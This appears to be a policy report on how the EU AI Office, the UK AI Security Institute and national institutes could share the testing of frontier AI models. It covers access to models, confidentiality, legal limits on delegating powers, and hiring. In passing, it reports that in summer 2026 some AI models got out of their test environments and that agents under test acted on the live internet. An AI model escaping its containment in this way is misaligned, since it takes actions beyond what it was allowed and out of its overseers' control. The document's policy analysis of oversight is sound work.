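The UK founded its institute in November 2023 as part of the science ministry. Its budget is roughly €75 million a year, according to a comparison in Bitkom's proposal for Germany. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. By March 2025 it had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluation, according to the Oxford policy brief *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

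Other testers also use the institute's tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect. In the agent tests, Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a statistical framework the institute developed, to estimate how much each setting affected the models' success.

The AI Security Institute also compares open models with closed ones. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The AI Office could make similar comparisons without asking a developer for anything.

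The institute depends on goodwill for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A delay that long could use up most of the time available for testing before a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping to build up British testing companies and researching ways to trace what AI agents do.

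### What formally links London and Brussels

The Network is the clearest formal link between the UK institute and the AI Office. The AI Office has a bilateral arrangement with Singapore's institute, described in EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. In April 2024 the EU and the US announced that the AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together, according to the Atlantic Council. An agreement with the UK would fit within the EU–UK Strategic Partnership, which leaders reaffirmed in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026).

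The UK has a much fuller agreement with Canada. They announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will develop compatible security standards, share information on risks and hold regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but have not committed to either. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The UK institute also signed a memorandum with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, covering information on model capabilities, evaluation methods and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

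The UK's ties with France and Germany look looser than its ties with Canada. France works with the UK through the Network, and the German digital ministry has spoken of exchanges between DE-AISI and the UK. Neither country appears to have a published agreement with the UK as detailed as Canada's. No EU country belongs to the Five Eyes, so a European agreement would need another channel for sharing secret findings.

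### The Oxford brief's four levels

Thurnherr and colleagues proposed a way to decide how closely the AI Office and the UK institute should work together on each of their common tasks. They distinguish four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration means solving a problem as a joint team. The two could develop standards, prepare for AI summits and evaluate models already on the market together, and pay for researchers to spend time in both offices.
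- Coordination means that each adapts its work to the other's. They could agree on who evaluates which systems, report results in the same way and meet regularly to interpret them.
- Communication means sharing information without expecting the other side to change course. The brief recommends this for risk monitoring and incident reports, because the two institutions may define an incident differently.
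- Separation means working independently. It suits evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, and cases where cooperation would cost more than it is worth or where political priorities differ.

Most tasks appear at more than one level, depending on how sensitive the work is. The brief also suggests that the UK institute research new methods and the most advanced capabilities while the AI Office works on standard procedures that regulators can use. British tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could help both the AI Office and companies that have to comply with the AI Act. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding.

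The brief's proposal for joint tests of released models suits the AI Act well, because the Commission can demand access to such models and the UK institute has more experience of testing them. The tests were to begin once the AI Office had a technical unit, which it now has. A channel for reporting incidents would also have been useful in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and agents being tested at the UK institute acted on the live internet. The AI Office could learn most from tests of unreleased models, but the brief largely leaves those to separate work.

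### Obstacles to a closer partnership

Developers show the UK institute unreleased models and confidential information because they trust it to protect both. If the institute passed these on to the AI Office without permission, it could lose access to the next model. The AI Office would also find it hard to share information with the institute. The experts appointed by the Commission owe the Commission confidentiality, and a company legally compelled to hand over its model would probably object if a foreign government saw the results.

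The AI Office's role as a regulator makes this harder. If British testers reported a dangerous capability, the Office could hardly ignore it, and a developer that volunteered for a British test might end up being fined by the Commission. Yet the Commission could not request measures against a systemic risk on the British finding alone. The Act requires it to do its own evaluation first, so the AI Office would still have to test the model.

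The AI Office could instead use its power to request information to ask the developer for any report from the UK institute. The institute would not break any promise that way. But if such requests became routine, developers might ask the institute to put less in writing.

The Commission might also consider appointing the UK institute, or some of its staff, as independent experts. It would then have to weigh the institute's agreements with developers, which include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A rival of Google could use that memorandum to challenge the appointment.

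The UK's position outside the EU adds political difficulties. It has no seat on the AI Board and cannot use the procedure by which national authorities ask the Commission to act. It also depends on American companies for early access to models, and the White House has shown that it can interrupt that access. The UK therefore has reason to be careful about helping a European regulator act against those companies. Thurnherr and colleagues noted growing tension between the US and the EU over technology regulation as early as March 2025.

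Testing methods are easier to share than findings, because they need not reveal anything about a particular developer. The two institutions already have experience of this from the July 2025 exercise. Some test material, such as questions about biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish, but the institutions could exchange it under a confidentiality agreement. A first memorandum could cover these methods and joint tests of open models, for which neither side needs a developer's permission.

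## Brussels, a pool of member states or a European institute

The EU could expand its testing of general-purpose models in three ways. The AI Office could hire more testers, national institutes such as INESIA and DE-AISI could share the work and pass their results to Brussels, or the EU could found a separate European institute. Under all three options, the Commission would remain the only body able to compel access to a model, unless the EU changed the AI Act. The best-known proposals would expand testing but mostly don't specify who should do it.

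### Who has proposed what

In May 2024 President Emmanuel Macron announced a French evaluation centre and said he wanted it to host a branch of the AI Office, according to DirectIndustry's *France’s Plans for AI Evaluation*. The branch would have supplied technical expertise for supervising models. Commission staff would have worked beside French testers, and the Commission would have kept the legal power. INESIA, which France set up eight months later, is a national arrangement. Stéphane Jourdain, who heads a testing division at LNE, told the magazine that countries should divide the tasks to avoid repeating each other's work.

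In autumn 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk, who cites a POLITICO report. This comes closest to a pool of national institutes, but she was speaking about international agreement, so she may also have meant institutes outside the Union. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised closer safety cooperation with Canada and the UK, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

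Hungary wants EU experts to have more power than any European tester has now. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team. The team's experts would join developers while they build and test a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, defended the idea in Brussels on 1 December (Bede, 2026). He argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that Europe would achieve more together than country by country. The proposal would almost certainly need new law, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

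The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, is more modest. In it, the Commission promised to support an "EU evaluation capacity" in 2027. Through a dedicated call, it would set up a body of testers that builds on member states' expertise, supports the AI Office and gives developers the option of a European outside evaluator. The Commission wants this soon because most leading evaluators that test models before release are based outside the EU. The capacity could grow into a European institute, but the plan does not give it regulatory powers or make it a certification body.

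Other groups have called for stronger testing that would fit any of the three designs. The AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want full enforcement and the capacity to verify what providers report, including their use of computing power and their evaluation results. The most demanding duties currently rest largely on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group also want Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

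### What each design involves

The table sets out how each design would probably work under current law.

| | Who tests | Who decides on measures | Who pays | What law must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger AI Office | The Office's own staff | The Commission | The EU budget | None |
| National pool | National institutes | The Commission | Mainly member states; the Commission for work it orders | None if institutes take part voluntarily |
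| European institute | The institute's own staff | The Commission, unless the law gives the institute limited powers | Mainly the EU budget | A new regulation to found it; the AI Act too if it is to demand access itself |

A national pool could start without legislation because the Commission can already appoint outside experts. Measures against a systemic risk must legally rest on the Commission's own evaluation. DE-AISI's tests would count as such an evaluation if the Commission had appointed the testers, but not if DE-AISI ran them under its own agreement with a developer.

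A compulsory pool would need a change to the Act. The drafters of the 2026 simplification law considered a similar duty for AI systems, modelled on competition law. National authorities would have had to assist the Commission, for example by carrying out on-site investigations, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU could try to extend that idea to model testing. Germany would probably resist, since it wants DE-AISI to stay out of regulation.

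An EU agency would normally need a founding regulation, which the Parliament and the Council would have to negotiate. The Commission can achieve part of the same goal faster by paying an existing organisation or a consortium to do the testing, as it seems to intend with its evaluation capacity. Such a body would be less certain to survive than an agency, because its funding could end with the contract.

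### How much an institute could decide

EU case law limits the power that an institute outside the Commission could hold. The Meroni doctrine comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body that the treaties never entrusted with it.

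The Court applied the doctrine more generously in 2014. The UK had challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set precise conditions for its use and left it open to judicial review.

A European institute could therefore easily run tests and publish reports, since a report binds nobody. It could probably also demand access to models, if the law specified which models and on what grounds. A decision to keep a model off the market is harder to delegate, because someone has to weigh the danger against what users and businesses would lose, and the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves much room for judgement. Hungary's safety team would face the same problem if its experts worked outside the Commission and could stop a model on their own judgement.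 The 2014 case suggests that the EU could still let an institute order a short suspension under tightly written conditions.

The EU already avoids this problem in banking. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for a failing bank, and the Commission normally has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to its discretionary parts. An AI institute could similarly recommend measures that the Commission would have to accept or reject by a short deadline. The doctrine does not restrict a larger AI Office, because the Office is part of the Commission, and it should not restrict a national pool that only supplies test results either.

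### Access and secrecy

The AI Office has the clearest advantage on released models because it can act for the Commission directly. It may be at a disadvantage before release. Euronews (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far favoured the UK institute because it has no regulatory power. Supporters of a larger AI Office could reply that voluntary access is unreliable even for a tester without regulatory power. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* that Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

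National institutes may also offer developers less confidentiality than it seems. Developers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary code, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations, and the European Commission counts on this rule to bring the new capacity's reports to the Office. The rule could plausibly cover a written report from DE-AISI too. Signatories would then have less reason to prefer a non-regulatory tester, though they might still value an informal warning that never becomes a report.

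Europe's dependence on foreign models weakens its bargaining position in all three designs. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Bucknall, Dreksler, Fox and colleagues (2026) build their plan around guaranteed access to the most capable AI, and they concentrate on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. They are mainly concerned with Europe's ability to use these models, but a government that fears losing access may also hesitate to press a developer for a test. The Commission would resist such pressure more easily than a single member state, because a developer that withdrew its model would lose the whole EU market.

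National institutes have an advantage when tests depend on secret information. They can draw on national security information that developers lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. ANSSI or the BSI may know which weaknesses real attackers are exploiting, and can design a test around them. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, which need not share information if they believe disclosure would harm their essential security interests.

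This is a good reason to keep some tests national, but not to leave all testing to member states. The AI Office needs no secret material to measure whether a model finds flaws in ordinary software. A government could also run a classified test itself and tell the Office only whether the model passed. The Office would then have to trust a result it could not check, and a developer could object if the Commission relied on it.

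### Pay and hiring

Hiring is the AI Office's main weakness. Its pay scales make it hard to compete for people from industry, while the UK institute has been able to pay more than usual civil service rates, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. A bigger budget would not solve either problem unless the Commission also changed how it hires.

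A separate European institute would not automatically be able to offer higher salaries than the Commission, because EU agencies generally use the same pay scales. Its founding law would need to include an exception. A contracted organisation could set its own salaries, which is a practical argument for building the evaluation capacity through a call.

National institutes have more varied rules, and Germany may free DE-AISI from the federal pay limits by making it a company. But better pay does not guarantee that staff will stay. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and UK governments, says there have been several cases of people on the British side leaving for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), which quotes Canal, reports that technical experts are moving to the private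 sector more broadly, particularly in the US and the UK.

A pool could limit the damage from such departures, since another institute could take over a test. It would also let testers stay in Paris or Berlin and keep their jobs. A new European institute would probably recruit some of its first staff from the AI Office, INESIA and DE-AISI, which could leave Europe with fewer working testers during the institute's first year.

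### Independence from trade and industrial aims

The European Commission supervises AI companies while it negotiates trade with the United States and tries to build a European AI industry. In its July plan, the Commission calls for "sovereign" European frontier models and estimates they will need hundreds of billions of euros. It has already given a consortium called EUROPA access to EU supercomputers to build an open-source model. If that model counts as posing systemic risk, the AI Office will have to supervise a product the Commission helped to create.

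Trade puts a different pressure on the Commission. Uuk summarises a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. The same concern might lead the Commission to postpone an awkward evaluation of an American model. Outside experts would help once an evaluation had begun, but they cannot make the Commission start one.

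National institutes have conflicts of interest too. France and Germany are working with the Commission to develop frontier AI, and the French economy ministry helps to steer INESIA. A pool would at least spread the work across several governments, so no single government could easily suppress a result.

A European institute could be more independent if its founding law gave it a protected budget and the right to choose its tests and publish the results. The Commission could still decline to act on its findings, but only in public. The Commission wants the planned evaluation capacity to help developers comply as well as to inform the regulator, so its independence would need particular care. If developers paid for the tests, the capacity would depend financially on the companies it assessed.

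Testers also need independent criteria. When OpenAI measured the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible, but points out that the company made it, and that extra experts would still be judging models by standards that providers set. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such judgements, so that it can compare and challenge them. The Office could do this now, whatever happens to the testing.

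### Duplication and fairness

Developers could face several overlapping requests if every government tests separately. CEPA warns of confusing and fragmented standards. A pool could avoid much of this by naming one institute to lead on each kind of risk and sending the developer a single request. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly recommend that the AI Office and the UK institute agree on who evaluates what.

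France and Germany would keep asking for access to models even if the AI Office or a European institute did most of the work, because they would still want to know how a model affects their own security. Repeating some tests is also useful. The British, American and Singaporean testers in the Network's first exercise discovered errors in their methods only because they had run the same test. Two teams can run the same test under a single access arrangement, so the developer does not have to negotiate twice.

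A national pool's weak point is fairness, since only France and Germany have institutes of this kind in the EU. Those two states would learn about dangers first and could choose tests that suited their own needs. Other states could send staff to the two institutes or ask for a say through the AI Board, but both arrangements would depend on French and German goodwill. Smaller states could be particularly exposed if a model's safeguards work less well in their languages and nobody in the pool tests the safeguards in those languages.

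A larger AI Office or a European institute would serve all 27 states on more equal terms. An institute would first need a location, and the contest between German states over DE-AISI suggests that choosing one could be hard. Macron's branch would also have favoured France, though the Commission could open several branches. Its Joint Research Centre already has sites in several member states.

### Two weeks before a release

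Suppose a company outside the EU plans to release a model with strong cyber abilities in two weeks. The AI Office should already know about it, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. But it is disputed whether the Commission can compel access before the model is on the market, so every tester would probably have to ask the company for access.

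With a larger AI Office, testing could start as soon as the company agreed, because the Office would not have to appoint anyone or negotiate with another institute. Pisonero Hernández reports that most of the staff in the Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the company refused, the Office could spend the fortnight consulting the AI Board and drafting an access decision, then issue it on the day of release. The public would then be using the model while the Office tested it. Any formal finding against the company would come later still, because the company must first have time to respond.

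Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party family, said after the summer's hacking incidents that the Commission's methods were unsuited to such fast developments, according to Uuk. More staff would shorten the testing, but to act quickly the Commission would also have to let officials make urgent decisions without a long internal procedure.

In a pool, the German and French institutes could divide the work. The BSI might test whether the model can break into company networks while ANSSI tests whether it can find new software flaws. With an access agreement and a shared confidentiality rule already in place, they could finish a basic set of tests before release and warn both governments. Without these arrangements, legal negotiations could easily take up the two weeks. The AI Office would receive the details only if the agreement allowed it, and other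 member states would have to wait for a summary.

A European institute with a standing access agreement could run the same tests in one place and alert the Commission and all member states together. If it found a serious danger, it could ask the developer to delay the release. The Commission would still have to decide whether it had the power to insist. But a new institute would have no such agreement, and the Commission does not expect to support its evaluation capacity until 2027.

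The US government could also tell the developer not to show the model to foreign testers, as it did with the UK institute in September, and this could last longer than the two weeks in this example. The European Commission plans to issue guidance by the end of 2026 on how European organisations should get access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws that access. The guidance will not oblige developers to grant access, so European testers might still have to wait until the model is released.
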